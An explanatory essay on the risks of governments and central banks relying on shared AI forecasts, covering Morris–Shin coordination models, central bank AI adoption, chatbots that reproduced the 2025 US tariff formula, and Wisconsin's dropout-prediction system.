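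Regulators often focus on how much the industry depends on a few AI suppliers. That matters if a supplier fails, but it is a poor guide to whether firms will trade alike, since models from different companies can make the same mistakes. Li and Bandyopadhyay recommend measuring the variety of decisions that reach the market. In their first two experiments, each model always supplied a third of the traders, but a model's share of the orders ranged from 3% to 79%.

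## AI forecasts as advice to governments

Regulators worry that financial firms with similar AI systems will trade alike, but central banks and ministries now use AI forecasts too. A mistake they share could last longer, because nobody can profit by trading against a ministry the way an investor can against hedge funds that share a wrong forecast. Suppose twenty central banks set interest rates using an AI forecast that inflation will fall to 2%, when it is heading for 4%. Traders who spot the mistake can buy bonds that pay more when inflation rises, and bond prices will then imply higher inflation. But the central banks choose their own interest rates and can ignore the bond market.

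Governments also get their results late and in small numbers. A change in interest rates usually takes a year or more to have its main effect on inflation, and many central banks decide on rates only about eight times a year. A good bettor needs about 1,500 bets to demonstrate an edge, which would take nearly two centuries at that pace. A central bank can learn faster, because the size of a forecasting error is more informative than a win or a loss. But it could still go years without noticing a consistent fault in its forecaster.

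Governments have one advantage over bettors, because a forecast keeps most of its value to them when others have it too. Ten countries along a river can all use the same flood forecast, and none is worse off because the others have it.

The exceptions are cases where governments compete. The first government to act on a forecast of a bad harvest can buy grain cheaply, but the price will have risen by the time twenty have bought. In a trade dispute, a good forecast of when the other side will give in is less useful if the other side also has it and can plan around it. A forecast of where an enemy will attack may become wrong if the enemy sees it and attacks somewhere else. In these cases, governments have the same reasons as hedge funds to keep forecasts secret or look for different ones.

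Governments often have little reason to differ from one another and sometimes prefer to act alike. A central bank that raises interest rates while others cut them tends to push up its currency, which hurts the country's exporters. Officials may also find a mistake easier to defend when others have made it too.

### A shared forecast when people want to match each other

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, modelled people who want to make the right decision but also to stay close to what others decide. They based the model on John Maynard Keynes's comparison of investors to readers in a newspaper beauty contest, who win by choosing the faces that other readers choose.

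Applied to central banks, the model gives each bank two sources of information. One is its own staff's analysis, whose errors are independent of other banks' errors. The other is a public forecast, such as one from a popular AI system, which every bank sees. Precision is one divided by the variance of a source's errors, and α is the precision of the public forecast and β that of the private analysis. The wish to match others, r, runs from 0 to 1. Each bank then gives the public forecast a weight of

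α/(α + β(1 − r))

and the rest of the weight to its own analysis. In the table, both sources have an error variance of 1, and the last column assumes a large number of banks.

| Wish to match others (r) | Weight on the public forecast | Average squared error of each decision | Squared error of the average decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
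| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The banks reasonably give the public forecast extra weight. Each bank knows that the others have seen the forecast but can't see that bank's private analysis, so the forecast is the better guide to what the others will do. The extra weight mainly harms the average decision because, as the economist Woodford notes, only the errors in the banks' private analyses tend to cancel out.

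Morris and Shin's best-known result is that better public information can lead to worse decisions. If r, the weight people put on matching each other's decisions, is 0.75 and there is no public forecast, the average squared error of a decision is 1. Adding a public forecast that is only an eighth as precise as the private analysis raises the error to 1.33, because people give the forecast far more weight than its precision justifies. They also point out that people who rely less on their own information have less reason to gather it. A ministry that mostly follows a shared AI forecast might reasonably cut its own research, and every other ministry might do the same.

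Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted the model but worked out how poor the public information has to be. A small improvement in its precision does harm only if

α/β < (2r − 1)(1 − r).

The right-hand side peaks at one eighth, when r is 0.75, and is zero or negative when r is 0.5 or less. Making public information more precise can therefore do harm only if it is less than an eighth as precise as the private information. Svensson thought this very unlikely for central banks, which spend far more on analysing the economy than any private person does. It also seems unlikely that a good AI forecast would be less than an eighth as precise as a ministry's own.

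Morris, Shin and Tong accepted these conclusions but qualified them in *Social Value of Public Information*, a reply published alongside Svensson's comment. A public forecast is better than none only if its precision is more than 2r − 1 times that of people's private information, where r is the weight people put on matching each other. The threshold is half when r is 0.75 but 90% when r is 0.95, so people who care about little except matching each other need a forecast almost as precise as their own information.

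Their other qualification matters more for AI because it concerns errors that the public forecast shares with people's private information. In their example, two people's private analyses contain the same mistake. A public forecast that leaves out the sources of this mistake has an error variance of 1, and people's decisions then have an average squared error of 0.347. Including those sources halves the forecast's error variance but raises the average squared error of the decisions to 0.389, because the forecast now repeats the mistake and people take the agreement as support. Svensson preferred a version in which the public forecaster averages many people's private information, and there the fuller forecast does much better, with an error of 0.2.

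An AI system may combine more evidence than any ministry could read, but it also uses many of the same statistics, research papers and newspapers as the ministry's staff. When the AI and the staff agree, an official can't easily tell whether they reached the same answer independently or relied on the same evidence.

The model also assumes that matching others' actions benefits one person only at another's expense, so it does nothing for the group as a whole. This assumption fits a beauty contest better than an epidemic, where neighbouring countries can save lives by acting together. A common forecast is therefore more useful for such decisions than the model implies.

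### What central banks use AI for

Central banks already use AI widely in forecasting. SEACEN, a regional training and research centre, surveyed 19 Asia-Pacific central banks for *Artificial Intelligence in Central Banking* (2026), and 95% listed economic analysis and forecasting as an application. But 11% said they did not yet use AI at all, so the 95% probably includes planned uses. In Central Banking's *Economics Benchmarks 2026 report* (2026), economics departments rated AI's effect on their work at an average of three out of five, almost 50% higher than in 2023 and 2024.

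EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026) reports that a machine-learning model at the Czech National Bank used weekly data to forecast quarterly economic output with an average error of 0.22 percentage points, compared with 0.21 for the bank's economists. The model's main advantage is therefore speed. The Bank of Ghana also uses AI in its inflation and growth forecasts so that policymakers can notice changes in the economy sooner, according to Business & Financial Times' *BoG targets faster policy response* (2026).

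The Czech model is a specialised system, and most central banks still rely on traditional methods, so these tools differ from a single chatbot that every central bank consults. Central Banking's *Central banks complement traditional models with AI* (2026) found that economists still prefer older statistical and economic models for forecasting, although most departments now add machine learning or AI. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (2026) describes the Bank of England's system of one central model and more than forty supplementary ones. Staff judgement plays such a large part that the published forecast is not the output of any one model. A mistake in an AI forecast would have to get past the staff and their other models before it affected interest rates.

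Some of the new tools could make central banks' methods more alike, however. *MaRCo@BIS* (Perez-Cruz, 2026) presents a toolkit from the Bank for International Settlements that lets an ordinary AI coding agent carry out economic analysis. The toolkit includes instructions for each task, a checked dictionary of standard models and a tested library of references. It should reduce coding errors, which differ from bank to bank and are fairly easy to find. But if many banks choose from the same list of models, their analyses may all miss whatever those models leave out.

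Such gaps would matter most when economic conditions are new. Euronews' *How AI is forcing central banks to rethink inflation and rates* (2026) reports that policymakers disagree about whether AI will first push prices up or down. No past data can answer that question, so forecasters trained on the same history could easily be wrong together.

Central banks also use financial markets to check their own views, and shared AI forecasts could make that check less useful. Morris, Shin and Tong warned in 2006 that the more a central bank shapes investors' beliefs, the more market prices reflect the bank's own views. The same could happen without any announcement from the bank if its staff and traders consult the same AI forecast.

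### Do different AI systems give governments the same advice?

Researchers have better evidence on how often models choose the same exam answers or shares than on whether they recommend the same policies. *Prompting for Policy* (2025) tested language models on a task close to a central bank's work. The models played more than 2,000 invented characters to repeat the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, producing 118,400 forecasts of four economic variables. These were about as accurate as the human forecasts, though look-ahead bias may have inflated the models' accuracy. The result also doesn't show how many independent forecasters the 2,000 characters are equivalent to.

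Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that he asked the FutureSearch and Preseen systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, with technical checks on each other's data centres. One estimate was 1% and the other was 2.2%. A government deciding whether to put effort into such a treaty would have got a similarly discouraging forecast from either company.

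The most famous claim that AI systems give the same policy advice concerns the tariffs that President Trump announced on 2 April 2025. For each country, the White House divided the US trade deficit in goods by US imports from that country and halved the result, with a minimum rate of 10%. A country that sold Americans $100 billion of goods a year and bought $40 billion from them would have faced a 30% tariff, half of the $60 billion deficit divided by $100 billion.

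The official version of the tariff formula looked more sophisticated because it also divided by two Greek letters, one for how strongly imports respond to their price and the other for how much of a tariff reaches the price. Axios' *How to read the White House's tariff formula* (2025) pointed out that officials had set them at 4 and 0.25, which multiply to 1, so dividing by them changes nothing.

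Users of the social network X soon noticed that chatbots recommended a similar calculation. Preston tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok for the Verge article *Trump's new tariff math looks a lot like ChatGPT's*. When asked for an easy way to calculate tariffs that would bring the American trade deficit with each country to zero, all four gave the same basic formula. Grok and Claude also suggested halving the result. The four systems disagreed about whether to add a 10% minimum to the other tariffs.

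The test showed that products from four competing companies can give the same questionable advice. But the question named the goal, asked for something easy and treated each country separately, which left few other answers. The test also took place after the announcement, so a chatbot that could search the web might have found the formula there. A fairer test would ask many systems open questions about trade policy and compare their answers.

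As Preston said, the test did not show that officials had used a chatbot. The formula is at least as likely to have come from an older source. The Washington Post's *Inside President Trump's whirlwind decision to blow up global trade* (2025) reported that the formula resembled a method that Peter Navarro, the president's trade adviser, had published during Trump's first term. According to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Weighed Even Bigger Tariffs in Push by China Hawk Navarro* (2025), Navarro had urged the president to adopt either a formula based on trade deficits or a 25% tax on all imports. The chatbots may have learned the idea from similar published material.

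Nobody in the Trump administration has clearly accepted responsibility for its tariff formula. *Trump's Tariff Formula Is Still Wrong* (2025), from the American think tank AEI, collected the conflicting accounts. The White House first credited the Council of Economic Advisers, whose chairman said that someone else in the administration had suggested it. Another adviser attributed it to the trade representative's office.

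AEI also found a mistake in the formula's logic. The study that officials cited implied that about 95% of a tariff reaches the import price, but the formula used 25%, so the calculated rates were up to four times too high. In the example above, the corrected rate would be about 16% before halving and 8% after, so the 10% minimum would apply. AEI calculated that the correction would have left most countries with only the minimum tariff.

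AEI's economists could publish the error in the tariff formula but could not trade against it. Share prices fell sharply after the announcement, but this reflected investors' view of the tariffs as a whole and did not show the White House which number in the formula was wrong. USTR's *Reciprocal Tariff Calculations* lists many later orders changing the rates and a February 2026 order ending some of the tariffs. The orders' titles refer to retaliation, trade talks and particular products, not to the error.

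### Wisconsin's school dropout predictions

A good government forecast can also make little difference. In 2012 Wisconsin's education department introduced a statistical model that estimated each middle-school student's chance of finishing high school on time. It used more than 40 facts about each student and school, such as test scores and family income. Schools saw each student's score and a label of low, moderate or high risk.

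In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) followed about 215,000 students. The prediction system they studied sorted students well. Nearly 97% of those labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group.

If schools had acted effectively on the warnings, the high-risk label would have been partly self-defeating, because labelled students would have got help and graduated. To measure this, Perdomo and colleagues compared students just either side of the cutoff for the label, who were almost identical except that only those on one side were labelled high risk. The label raised their chance of graduating by an estimated five percentage points, with an uncertainty range from a two-point fall to a twelve-point rise. A five-point gain would be about the difference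 between a fairly weak school and a good one, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect. An earlier federal trial in 73 schools found that a similar system slightly reduced chronic absence but had no effect on the other outcomes measured.

Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools may have lacked the guidance and money to help students after a warning. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds that the department gave schools no firm rules for acting on the scores and did not systematically record what the schools did. It therefore had no good way to learn which kinds of help worked.

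They also found that within a school, a student's own characteristics were only weakly related to graduation, and that five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Choosing students using only information about their schools and districts would have identified a group at least as suitable for extra help as the individual scores did. Ranking students more precisely adds little when the main problem is that some schools need more resources.

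A shared system also repeated the same error across the state. Among students who really had an 80% chance of graduating, the system gave White students a score of about 35% and other students about 60%. A school that helped the lowest-scoring students first would have put White students ahead of others who were equally at risk. If each school had made its own judgements, some might have made the opposite mistake.

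In October 2023 the department withdrew the scores. It told school districts that it was pausing the system to look for tools that met the current needs of staff and students (Wisconsin DPI, 2023).

### Would officials follow a good forecast?

The hopeful case is partly that AI forecasts cost less. Alexander notes that consulting a team of human superforecasters can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars, so institutions do it only for a few important questions. An AI forecaster makes it practical for a small ministry to check hundreds of plans. Alexander also expects people to accept a figure such as 11% from a machine that they would find suspiciously precise from a person. Officials could easily cite a well-known AI system with a good record, and people in different parties might think it less biased than a human expert.

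Alexander doubts that this would change much, however, because governments already adopt policies that almost no informed expert supports and would ignore an AI forecaster too. The tariff decision supports his doubt. According to the Washington Post, staff from several agencies had developed more sophisticated options, and the president chose the simple formula less than three hours before the announcement. Even if someone in the White House had asked a chatbot, the answer would probably have come with a warning. All four chatbots in The Verge's test mentioned complications, and Gemini added that many economists doubt tariffs can balance trade.

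Better forecasts are more likely to improve policy where officials already have to use a forecast to make a decision. A central bank must set interest rates whatever its forecast is, and its staff compare the forecast with the result. Wisconsin's schools had no such routine, and the White House was free to choose among its options for political reasons. Wider use of AI in central banks also raises the question of who is accountable for a decision when AI has shaped the information behind it (Mustacchi, 2026, *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?*).

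Officials may also have good reasons to reject a forecast. Alexander's movement is campaigning for the treaty to which the two AI systems gave such low odds. Alexander found the odds worrying but did not give up, reasoning that such an unusual question is unlike the ones on which AI forecasters have a good record. The objection is fair, because tests of these forecasters mostly cover events that settle within months. But an official could raise the same objection to almost any unwelcome long-term forecast, and would probably have left office before anyone could check the forecast.
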